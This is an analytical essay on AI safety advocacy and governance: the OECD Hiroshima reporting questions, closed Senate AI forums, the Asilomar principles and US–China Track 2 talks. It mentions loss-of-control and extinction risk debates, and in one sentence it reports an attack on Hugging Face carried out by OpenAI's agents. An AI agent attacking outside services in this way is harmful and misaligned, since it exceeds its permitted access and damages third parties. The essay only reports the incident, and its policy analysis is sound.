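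Both versions of the questionnaire are public. The original, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, required companies to explain how they classified risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but did not cover thresholds or whistleblowers. The second version, the OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, adds a compulsory question on how a company defines the thresholds at which severe risks may be considered unreasonable. A company without formal thresholds may describe the policies or decision process it uses instead.

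The new version therefore confirms half of CeSIA's claim. In the questions on identifying risks, the OECD asks how companies receive reports of problems and reward people who disclose them, but does not mention whistleblower protection. If that addition survived editing, it is in a later part.

The documents do not show who was responsible for the change. When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, it credited a pilot in seven countries and "input from individual experts", whom it did not name. CeSIA may have proposed the threshold question alone, or several experts may have asked for it. There is also no public record of what companies said against it.

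The new question may not achieve much. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports from the first round, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Several organisations had marked multiple questions "not applicable", and the open-ended answers were hard to compare. Version 2.0 has many more tick-boxes, but companies still answer the threshold question in their own words. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published about thirty new reports, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not check what companies write. Still, the question gives journalists, customers and regulators a public answer they can quote back to a company.

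Outsiders will find CeSIA's other results harder to judge. A UNESCO working group was drafting a report on red lines for AI. The draft covered ways that people should not use AI but had no section on how AI systems themselves must not behave. Charbel-Raphael says CeSIA objected, wrote the missing section and got it into the draft. Readers of the final report will see the section, but without the earlier draft they can't tell what changed or how the group's members argued about it.

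He also believes that CeSIA was the first organisation to present on loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer correct or stop, at three major international institutions. He can't name them publicly, so the public can't check the claim, though he offers proof in private.

### What nobody outside can correct

Charbel-Raphael opens his case with fourteen important events that he attributes to private work, among them persuading the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak that AI was dangerous. After readers of the published list objected that it seemed to claim credit, he added that CeSIA had been absent from "the vast majority of those rooms". He also accepts that public pressure may have made officials willing to listen.

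One of the critics, who works in the same French circles, argued that private work has no such correction loop, because nobody outside sees a bad memo and its author faces no criticism or loss of reputation. If only three or four officials matter, a poor memo from one organisation can also end all the others' access to them, and those organisations may never learn why.

Private advice gets some feedback, since an official who dislikes a memo can stop replying, but the official may not be able to spot a technical mistake. Any reader of ControlAI's shutdown amendment could notice that it left out unreleased AI systems. The same gap in a private memo would probably go unnoticed unless the official was a specialist.

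The critic had a related worry about inexperience. Charbel-Raphael answered that the useful-assistant approach is meant to avoid clumsy politics, and that CeSIA takes advice from politically experienced people. These measures would help with tact more than with accuracy. CeSIA could improve accuracy by showing memos to an independent expert before sending them, or by publishing them once the official has decided.

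The critic also thought that trusted advisers have a reason to avoid raising new and disturbing subjects, and may slow officials down. Charbel-Raphael agrees that at some point advisers must say what they believe or risk becoming sycophants. One of his solutions is to invite officials to hear someone blunter. AI Safety Connect, which organises events alongside the international AI summits, arranged for policymakers to meet Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher who considers catastrophe almost certain. Some were shaken afterwards. This lets the host keep a reputation for moderation, but officials still don't learn how far the host agrees with the speaker.

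Charbel-Raphael measures success partly by how often official documents repeat CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials adopt wording they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that officials have shaped CeSIA's advice more than CeSIA has shaped policy. Charbel-Raphael lists this among the limits of private work.

The OECD questionnaire gives Alfour some support. The original version already mentioned unreasonable risks, and a footnote to the new question refers to the commitments on thresholds that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. A year before the new question appeared, OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) described a "High" capability level that required safeguards before release and a "Critical" level that required them before further development. OpenAI therefore had little new to report. The question matters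 more for companies that have never set such limits, because they now have to describe what they do instead. Charbel-Raphael defends modest requests like this on the ground that they can pass, while campaigners who aim only for a moratorium may neglect them.

Access to an official can also end suddenly. Charbel-Raphael counts this among the strongest objections to his approach, which depends on who holds office that year. He concedes that legislatures and public pressure work more slowly but better survive a hostile government. A question in an OECD questionnaire remains after the person who accepted it has left. But Charbel-Raphael has also written that a recommendation is brittle if nobody remembers the reason for it, because nobody can then defend it when it becomes inconvenient. A new official who inherits the question may never see the memo that explained it.

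### Officials who have not heard the argument

Charbel-Raphael also wrote the forum post mentioned earlier that calls political will the bottleneck in AI safety. He argues that companies and governments are not using precautions that researchers already understand, such as reporting incidents and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, so more research will not help much by itself. What governments do will depend on roughly 100 to 1,000 people, and he thinks most of them have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI.

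He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he met at international forums had not had even a first conversation about it. Some people in charge of AI in a government did not know what a jailbreak is (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules). After Mythos, ministerial advisers became more concerned about hacking but usually stopped there, and some asked whether it was "just hype". He would agree that Anthropic is good at marketing but insist that the trend was real. An official might well accept this more readily from a familiar adviser than from a campaigner. This account relies on one advocate's recollections.

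He is just as critical of his own side, saying that almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely to him about human extinction obscure the subject in public. About ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed the red-lines appeal, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named none, not even cyberattacks. The drafters feared that officials would dismiss the whole submission if it mentioned a risk they didn't believe in. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, pushed the group to name the risks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission. CeSIA had itself removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

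The ten organisations avoided exposure that could have discredited them, but their caution had a serious drawback, because an official reading their letter could reasonably conclude that they were not very worried. The submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance may show the same caution. Of 1,534 submissions, about 7 per cent raised some form of loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent discussed extinction or a similar catastrophe. Charbel-Raphael sees self-censorship in these figures, though many of the submitting organisations may care more about other problems.

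He admits there is a real danger that an organisation could lose its invitations by being frank, so he proposes that some groups advise officials privately while others campaign. He also wants advocates to agree on a few shared demands, and he thinks officials are more likely to be persuaded when they hear the same message from several independent people. These two aims conflict if the advocates coordinate in private, because an official who receives similar memos from four organisations may take them for four separate judgements when the organisations had agreed on the message beforehand.

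## The US Senate's closed AI forums of 2023

Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, held nine private meetings on AI called the AI Insight Forums. Unlike ControlAI and CeSIA, which had to ask politicians and officials for their time, Schumer's guests came at the Senate's invitation. They included people who disagreed with one another, so someone informed was more likely to object to a weak safety proposal.

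Schumer, a Democrat, ran the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. When he announced them in June, he argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough. The four senators had already arranged three briefings on AI for their colleagues, one of them classified. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reconstructs what happened at the forums from official statements, interviews with guests and leaks.

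### Who came

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
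| 6 December | National security | 21 |

Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The balance varied a good deal between sessions. About 60 per cent of the guests at the opening session were well-known figures from technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Guests at the national security session came largely from defence and technology firms, but two civil-liberties groups and one trade union also took part.

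More than 65 of the 100 senators came to the opening session, but attendance then fell sharply. Apart from the four hosts, 11 senators came to at least part of the two forums on 8 November, and five came on 29 November. The session that most senators attended was also one of those in which industry had the most seats.

Each guest at the opening session had three minutes to speak, according to an attendee who spoke to Fortune (2023) anonymously because of the forum's rules. Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, brought up the risk to human existence. Senators could not ask questions. Schumer asked the guests whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

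### The doomsday session

The eighth forum covered long-term risk and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Seventeen guests had an hour to discuss risks and then an hour to discuss solutions. Besides the hosts, only Senators Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla attended any of it.

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) told the guests the goal was "not to cause panic" and asked them to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity and nuclear power. He then gave each guest thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)".

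Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put his p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, in the double digits. He thought the exact number was unimportant because any such risk was unacceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, gave no number and compared the danger to other unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator.

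Several guests said zero, and Russell said afterwards that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Nobody outside the forum can check his claim, because the Senate did not publish the answers. The guests included Anthropic's chief scientist, OpenAI's head of preparedness and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the public had good reason to want to know each of their answers.

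Guests also argued over whether to worry mainly about systems that outperform people or about present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, that might grow into larger ones. Some suggested that companies warn of disaster to get rules that keep out competitors, but others quickly rejected the idea.

The written statements give a better record. Guests could submit up to five pages, and *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists submissions from 15 of the 17. The two missing are from the representative of the trade-union federation AFL-CIO and a Georgetown University specialist on China.

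Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, was as blunt as anything ControlAI later told British lawmakers. He wrote that present systems posed no threat to human existence, but that AI quickly surpasses people at each task it learns to automate. Because developers do not understand how their systems work, he argued, the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment is human extinction. He asked Congress to consider several measures:

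- a new office with the power to license the development of frontier AI
- until that exists, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, with results going to the government's AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in a national-security emergency
- a registry recording the location, owner and use of advanced AI chips, and more money to enforce export controls on them
- an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe

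Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, took the other side, calling talk of developers "playing God" misleading. Omaar argued that new technologies often prompt claims that humanity has lost control, and that policymakers should stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims.

Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panellists had taken a calmer approach than the experts who warn of a threat to civilisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. That may describe the mood in the room, but it poorly summarises Bourgon's statement. Readers can see this only because the Senate released the written submissions.

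### Privacy and its critics

Outside the first forum, Schumer said the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). The wider argument for holding the forums in private was that senators could ask basic questions and would have no cameras to perform for. But they could not ask questions at the first session, so most of the senators who took part never got this benefit. Some still found the session useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said she had expected very little and had learned a lot.

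Later sessions were more open-ended, and the hosts asked questions. At the fourth, this format let the head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI talk at length, until a union leader replied that employers also use such tools to watch workers. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity, ran out of time to say more about how lending algorithms harm communities of colour.

The forums were less secret than a meeting under the Chatham House Rule, because the Senate named the guests and some of them gave interviews. But the public could not find out what senators asked or whether anyone answered objections well.

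Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Josh Hawley, a Republican, refused to go. Journalists asked why even they could not watch. Lazzaro (2023) complained in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that the government was limiting who took part in the conversation. The film-maker Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the first 43 guests represented artists.

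The longest-running objection comes from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. In June 2023 two of its leaders, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer, asking him to publish the materials from the senators' earlier briefings, open future meetings to the public and hear from people harmed by badly designed AI systems. After the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argued in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the closed meetings had contributed to the failure of AI legislation, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they mattered.

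That last claim is doubtful. Three Senate committees or subcommittees held ordinary hearings on AI in the week of the first forum, and Hawley helped lead one. Bills that had public hearings also failed. The more convincing complaint is about the record. Company heads who would have had to answer senators' questions in public gave three-minute talks in private instead.

### How much testing took place

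Of the proposals raised at the forums, licensing came closest to being tested. At the opening session IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing that other companies favoured. At the second forum somebody proposed a federal agency to license AI. Another guest, Evan Smith of the software company Altana, told VentureBeat that he had heard "firm and persuasive objections" and that he feared leaving five or six companies in control of the technology. Six weeks later Bourgon proposed licensing again, but only for frontier AI. This narrower rule would spare most small companies, which answers part of Smith's objection, but a few large developers might still find licences easiest to get. Nothing in Bourgon's statement suggests that he knew about the earlier argument.

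Guests at the seventh forum discussed the NO FAKES Act, which senators had published as a discussion draft in October to protect people's voices and likenesses from digital copying. The actors' union supported it. The Motion Picture Association did not yet, and said it was working with the sponsors' staff on stronger protection for free speech. Because the draft was published, the association's lawyers could object to particular provisions and ask for different ones. Nobody could do that with the proposals in the doomsday session, which had no bill text. Seventeen guests sharing two hours would have had about seven minutes each if no senator spoke.

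Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. People agree easily when the question is whether government should have a role at all. A few senators learned a good deal about AI from the forums and saw who opposed whom, but they learned little about whether a chip registry or a licensing office would work.

### What reached the roadmap

The four senators, who called themselves the AI Working Group, published their conclusions in May 2024 as the *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. In it they thanked more than 150 experts and linked to the experts' written statements. Most of the recommendations are for Senate committees to consider or develop something, and the roadmap contains no bill. The senators' most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence.

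The Senate AI Working Group kept some of the safety agenda in its roadmap, in a weaker form. It suggested basing rules on what AI systems can do, and asked committees to work out when the law should require tests before release. It also asked them to define artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. The roadmap includes a close match to Bourgon's request for more money to enforce export controls, but nothing close to the licensing office, the chip registry or the international coalition.

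The senators may have left out licensing because the objections persuaded them, because Republicans would not support it, or because it was never a serious possibility. The roadmap does not explain why they rejected any proposal, so it is of limited use to an advocate who wants to improve one.

Civil-society groups, including Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute, replied with a "shadow report" called *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They argued that industry had too much influence over the process and that the senators had offered companies public money when the country needed enforceable rules. Their priorities included discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, competition and the environmental cost of AI. Because they concentrated on harms that AI was already causing, they did not take up the proposals on extinction risk that the roadmap had left out.

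Hickok and Rotenberg also criticise the roadmap's emphasis on funding and note that it mentions data centres only once. In exit polls at the November 2026 elections, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Public hearings in 2023 might have brought this concern out sooner, though far fewer Americans then lived near a planned data centre.

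### What became law

During the forums, Schumer said legislation was months away, "not days, not years". Bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data all later failed, despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Congress did not provide the $32 billion a year.

The law that comes closest to being a result of the forums is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap had recommended that committees consider a law on such images. But the act's main sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not among the forums' hosts, and victims had been campaigning for it, so the roadmap probably contributed little to its passage.

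Congress passed no legislation on the safety of frontier AI. The main federal requirement that developers report their safety tests came from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, two days before the third and fourth forums. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

### Open and closed sessions in 2026

The Associated Press story *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (April 2026) covered a roundtable of two House subcommittees that was open to the public and streamed live, according to *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), from Representative Burlison's office. The headline, which Representative Min's office kept when it reposted the text, makes the meeting sound private, but it was quiet mainly because the rest of Congress was busy with surveillance powers,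 the war with Iran and a budget dispute.

Eric Burlison, the Republican who opened the House Oversight Committee's roundtable on AI, called it an informal discussion and invited members to ask questions at any time, according to the committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026). Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, did not think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, a Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to act in time.

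These members asked basic and even embarrassing questions on camera, so a looser format may give lawmakers much of what Schumer wanted without closing the meetings. But one thinly reported meeting is weak evidence, and members might have been more guarded in front of the heads of the largest AI companies.

That spring, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel of American and Chinese scientists on the threat from AI. He said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. The eighth forum had discussed the threat for two hours, but with six senators present and no transcript, it left so little record that a sitting senator could overlook it.

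By September, the risk of human extinction from AI was widely discussed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes a panic among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Schumer had asked his guests for such estimates nearly three years earlier.

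Sanders now chose a closed format, inviting senators of both parties to a private briefing. In his letter, quoted in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026), he wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions". The one-hour briefing was scheduled for 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

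Cotra could answer detailed questions about an actual incident, which nobody at the 2023 forums could have done. But none of the speakers was a sceptic like Omaar, so senators had to raise any objections themselves. In this respect the session was more like one of ControlAI's briefings than Schumer's forums.

*MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Tegmark said afterwards that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, and that he called for an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the one that approves medicines. As a speaker, Tegmark was not the best judge of how lawmakers reacted.

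A week after the briefing, Sanders and the House Democrat Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders had proposed the ban before the briefing, which may have been meant to win support for it. Gold had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that other senators were already preparing a separate safety bill with backing from both parties.

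By then the House had gone home until after the elections, according to McDaniel's *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson joined AI executives at the White House at the end of September and promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

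## Asilomar and the unofficial US–China talks

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought together AI researchers, company heads, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree on principles for developing AI. Unlike Schumer's guests, who gave their views but had no part in writing the senators' roadmap, the Asilomar participants worked on the text themselves and then voted on it, approving 23 principles.

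### A trial run in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute had tried the format two years earlier in San Juan. According to its *2015 A Year in Review*, about 80 people attended, at a time when few AI researchers were thinking about safety. By the end, essentially everyone had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, and thousands of others signed later.

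FLI kept the media out and said the meeting would follow "Chatham House Rules". According to Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), this meant that nobody could share a person's talk or statements without that person's permission. The actual Chatham House Rule lets guests repeat what they hear as long as they don't name the people there. FLI did almost the reverse by restricting what guests could repeat and publishing a group photograph with everyone's name under it.

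The Asilomar organisers called their confidentiality policy a "FrieNDA", a pun on "NDA". FLI would post talks only if the speaker approved, though Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, expected nearly everything to go online. Anyone can now watch Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and others discuss superintelligence on stage. But the published programme has no recordings of the breakout sessions, and a guest wrote in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that the policy discouraged detailed accounts of who said what. Outsiders therefore cannot follow the arguments over the principles.

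The same guest thought the programme helped protect researchers from embarrassment. FLI put an afternoon on superintelligence between sessions on unemployment and other familiar subjects, so a sceptical professor could attend without seeming to endorse the strangest topic. One well-received talk on "breaking the taboo" on safety research included the story of a postdoc who hid an interest in the subject from a professor who was secretly working on it too.

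### How a long list became 23 principles

Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. The organisers collected published reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and listed the views they found on how to manage it.
2. They condensed the list into draft principles by looking for overlap and simplifying.
3. They surveyed the guests before the conference, asking for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
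4. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles. They suggested new ones, reworded others and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers surveyed all the guests on every version and kept only those that at least 90 per cent supported.

Conn's list of attendees has about 157 names, including organisers and staff. If all of them had voted, 16 people could have blocked a principle by withholding support. The 90% threshold made it hard for a bare majority to speak for everyone, but a new idea that three-quarters of the room supported would also have failed.

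The organisers had already selected for agreement by looking for overlap between earlier reports. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended and signed, saw this as the list's main merit. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he called the principles something like a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House. Asilomar is therefore more useful as a test of which existing ideas were widely acceptable than as a source of new ones.

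The quality of the discussion varied between tables. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated the Slate Star Codex author's table, explaining the moral basis of each suggestion and leading the group to "what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer". The author's friends at other tables reported anything from eye-rolling to arguments that nearly came to blows. A good moderator can improve a draft quickly, but a group that finds the moderator's conclusion obvious may not have tested it thoroughly.

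Guests added principles and rewrote others, but it is hard to say how much this improved the text. FLI's account mentions the competing versions but does not reproduce them or give the vote on each principle. The closest thing to an earlier draft is FLI's 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, which called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. The Asilomar principle on the subject says only that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", which a government could accept while building such weapons. The 90 per cent rule may have kept a ban out, or nobody may have proposed one.

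### What the signatories thought they had signed

The guests could not agree on how powerful AI would become, so one of the principles, "Capability Caution", advises against being too sure about the limits of its abilities.

Two signatories, both recorded as supporters in a vote, then gave FLI nearly opposite interpretations of the sentence. Roman Yampolskiy, the researcher whom AI Safety Connect later introduced to policymakers, took it to mean that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but said it "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He considered that idea a distraction from job losses and terrorism.

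Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, defended loose wording. When Gizmodo asked him about the principle that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence", he replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." The point was to make developers think about consequences at all. This is a reasonable aim for a field that had only just begun to discuss safety openly, but a regulator can't enforce a sentence that its supporters interpret differently. Lin, too, signed but noted that nobody had defined "beneficial", and told Gizmodo that the conference had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values and little about what those values were.

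Vague wording can also hide a gap. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the privacy principle gives people rights over the data they generate but ignores data that others collect about them. A consumer lawyer might have caught this omission in a published draft.

The problem with vague wording became clearer in March 2023, when FLI called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its open letter cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles, including one saying that people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". Lin had warned in 2017 that everything depended on how one defined "commensurate". FLI now took it to require a pause, which people who had approved the principle had never agreed to. Yann LeCun, a speaker at Asilomar and by then chief AI scientist at Facebook's parent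 company, Meta, publicly refused to sign the letter because he disagreed with its premise.

### Who chose the guests

Blue and Hogan mainly object to the model itself, which FLI borrowed from biology. In 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the same conference centre to set safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, after a voluntary pause in the research. Their recommendations became the basis of US funding guidelines, and the scientists avoided stricter regulation. Critics have long complained that experts decided which risks counted and left the public to accept the result.

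Some of the original organisers later shared some of this doubt. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, participants concluded that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology because opinions had become too divided, scientists' assurances no longer satisfied the public, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to regulate themselves. All three conditions now apply at least as strongly to AI.

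Blue and Hogan overstate part of their case. They say more than 1,000 people attended the 2017 conference, about six times the number on FLI's list, and describe its outcome as a way to strengthen industry's control. Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI all had people there, and Musk was a sponsor and a speaker. But people from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch also attended, along with critics of the industry such as Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker.

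The vote measured agreement only among the people the organisers invited. Sixteen more sceptics could have defeated any of the principles, and a rejected one might have passed with sixteen fewer. The published result also doesn't show whether the civil-liberties groups present supported the privacy principle or were among the 10 per cent who could be outvoted.

The conference was more successful at showing researchers that their colleagues took safety seriously. Slate Star Codex credits Asilomar with creating common knowledge that everyone valued safety research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". ControlAI later tried to do the same for MPs with its list of signatures. Nearly 2,300 people, including 880 AI or robotics researchers, had endorsed the Asilomar principles by the time of Gizmodo's report. California lawmakers quoted all 23 principles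 in a 2018 resolution (text on LegiScan), but developers who ignored them faced no penalty.

A later group has dropped the vote. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a secretariat adopts principles "on the basis of deliberations among more than 100 experts". These principles are worded much more firmly than those of 2017, and require that AI systems never weaken the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons. Because there was no vote, readers can't tell how many of the experts agreed.

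According to Slate Star Codex, the 2017 guests were mostly American and European, and they realised that although some of them had good connections to their own governments, they lacked similar contacts in China and Russia. They had just agreed that AI teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but their most likely rivals in a race were largely absent.

### Talks without an official mandate

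In a Track 2 dialogue, experts from different countries meet without an official mandate but may report back to their governments. The best-documented one on AI is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public event where participants described the dialogue's history.

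After a session on AI at a Beijing conference in July 2019, Brookings proposed the talks to a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua center. The first round took place that October, and by January 2025 there had been eleven. The teams stayed largely the same and met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. The Minderoo Foundation, set up by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the talks.

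Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, feared that each country would build up military AI because the other was doing so, with no channel for explaining its intentions. Meserole thought rules against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between the United States and the Soviet Union and then reached other countries, and hoped rules for AI might develop the same way.

The participants soon found that they were using the same terms for different things, and could not tell whether they disagreed about a policy or only about a word. A joint working group spent months on a glossary of AI terms, which both institutions published in August 2024. This work is slow, but it can show that an American proposal for "human control" means something else in Chinese before any diplomat presents it.

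R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the unofficial talks for years, thinks their main advantage is that experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". Governments don't have to withdraw an idea that goes badly, because they never proposed it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman adds that officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies.

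Deniability also keeps the public from learning which side objected to a proposal, or whether an expert spoke independently or passed on an official position. Failed ideas leave no public record, so the next group of experts may try them again. Keeping the same people for years builds trust and lets them return to old arguments, but it also gives them fewer new critics.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

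The best candidate for a success is the statement President Biden and President Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's account, carried in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had not said this before.

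Colin Kahl, who led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, said two months later that they had revealed a shared wish to keep people in control of nuclear launches, and that the group was "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed it. Meserole saw some evidence that starting with two countries had worked. Forrest, the funder, made the strongest claim, saying that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

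The order of events is consistent with a link between the unofficial talks and the Lima meeting. In December 2020, a year after the first round of talks, John Allen, then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, who chaired the Tsinghua center, published a joint article in the magazine *Noema* on reducing the risks of military AI. The glossary appeared three months before the Lima meeting. Fu's career in the foreign ministry gave the experts a plausible route to Chinese officials.

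But the American government had already reached the same position. Its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the official statement of US nuclear policy, committed the US to keeping a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. So the talks were not needed to persuade Washington, at least by 2022, and China was also receiving the request through public and official channels.

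Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy when the 2022 review came out, and only later led the American team in the unofficial talks. The talks may therefore have introduced the Chinese experts to an existing American commitment, rather than letting experts develop a new idea that their leaders then adopted. That would still have been useful, since it could have helped prepare the Chinese government to accept the commitment.

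Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave reporters another explanation on the day of the agreement. He said neither country was about to hand its weapons to AI, but both led the field, and human control was "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan calls the agreement the first substantive joint statement by the two presidents on AI's risks to national security, though he allows that it may sound like an easy win.

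The unofficial talks probably made the idea more familiar in Beijing, and may have helped Chinese officials judge whether the Americans meant it. There is no good public evidence that the talks caused the statement. Testing whether they did would require Chinese records showing when officials first took up the idea and from whom. The available accounts come from people who took part in the talks or paid for them.

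The joint wording is also narrower than the American policy. The 2022 review covered actions that inform a president's decision, such as judging whether a missile warning is real, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. A president could personally order a nuclear strike after an AI system had wrongly reported an attack, and both governments would still have kept their word. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a policy paper, describes the statement more broadly, as an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which would normally include warning and communication systems. The paper then suggests official talks on military AI as a possible next step.

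Years of unofficial discussion did not make official talks go smoothly. After Biden and Xi had agreed to discuss AI, Brookings promised in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that its dialogue with Tsinghua would support both governments. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings China center, called the one official meeting under Biden "shambolic". The two sides arrived with different ideas of what was on the agenda, a problem that a glossary could not have prevented.

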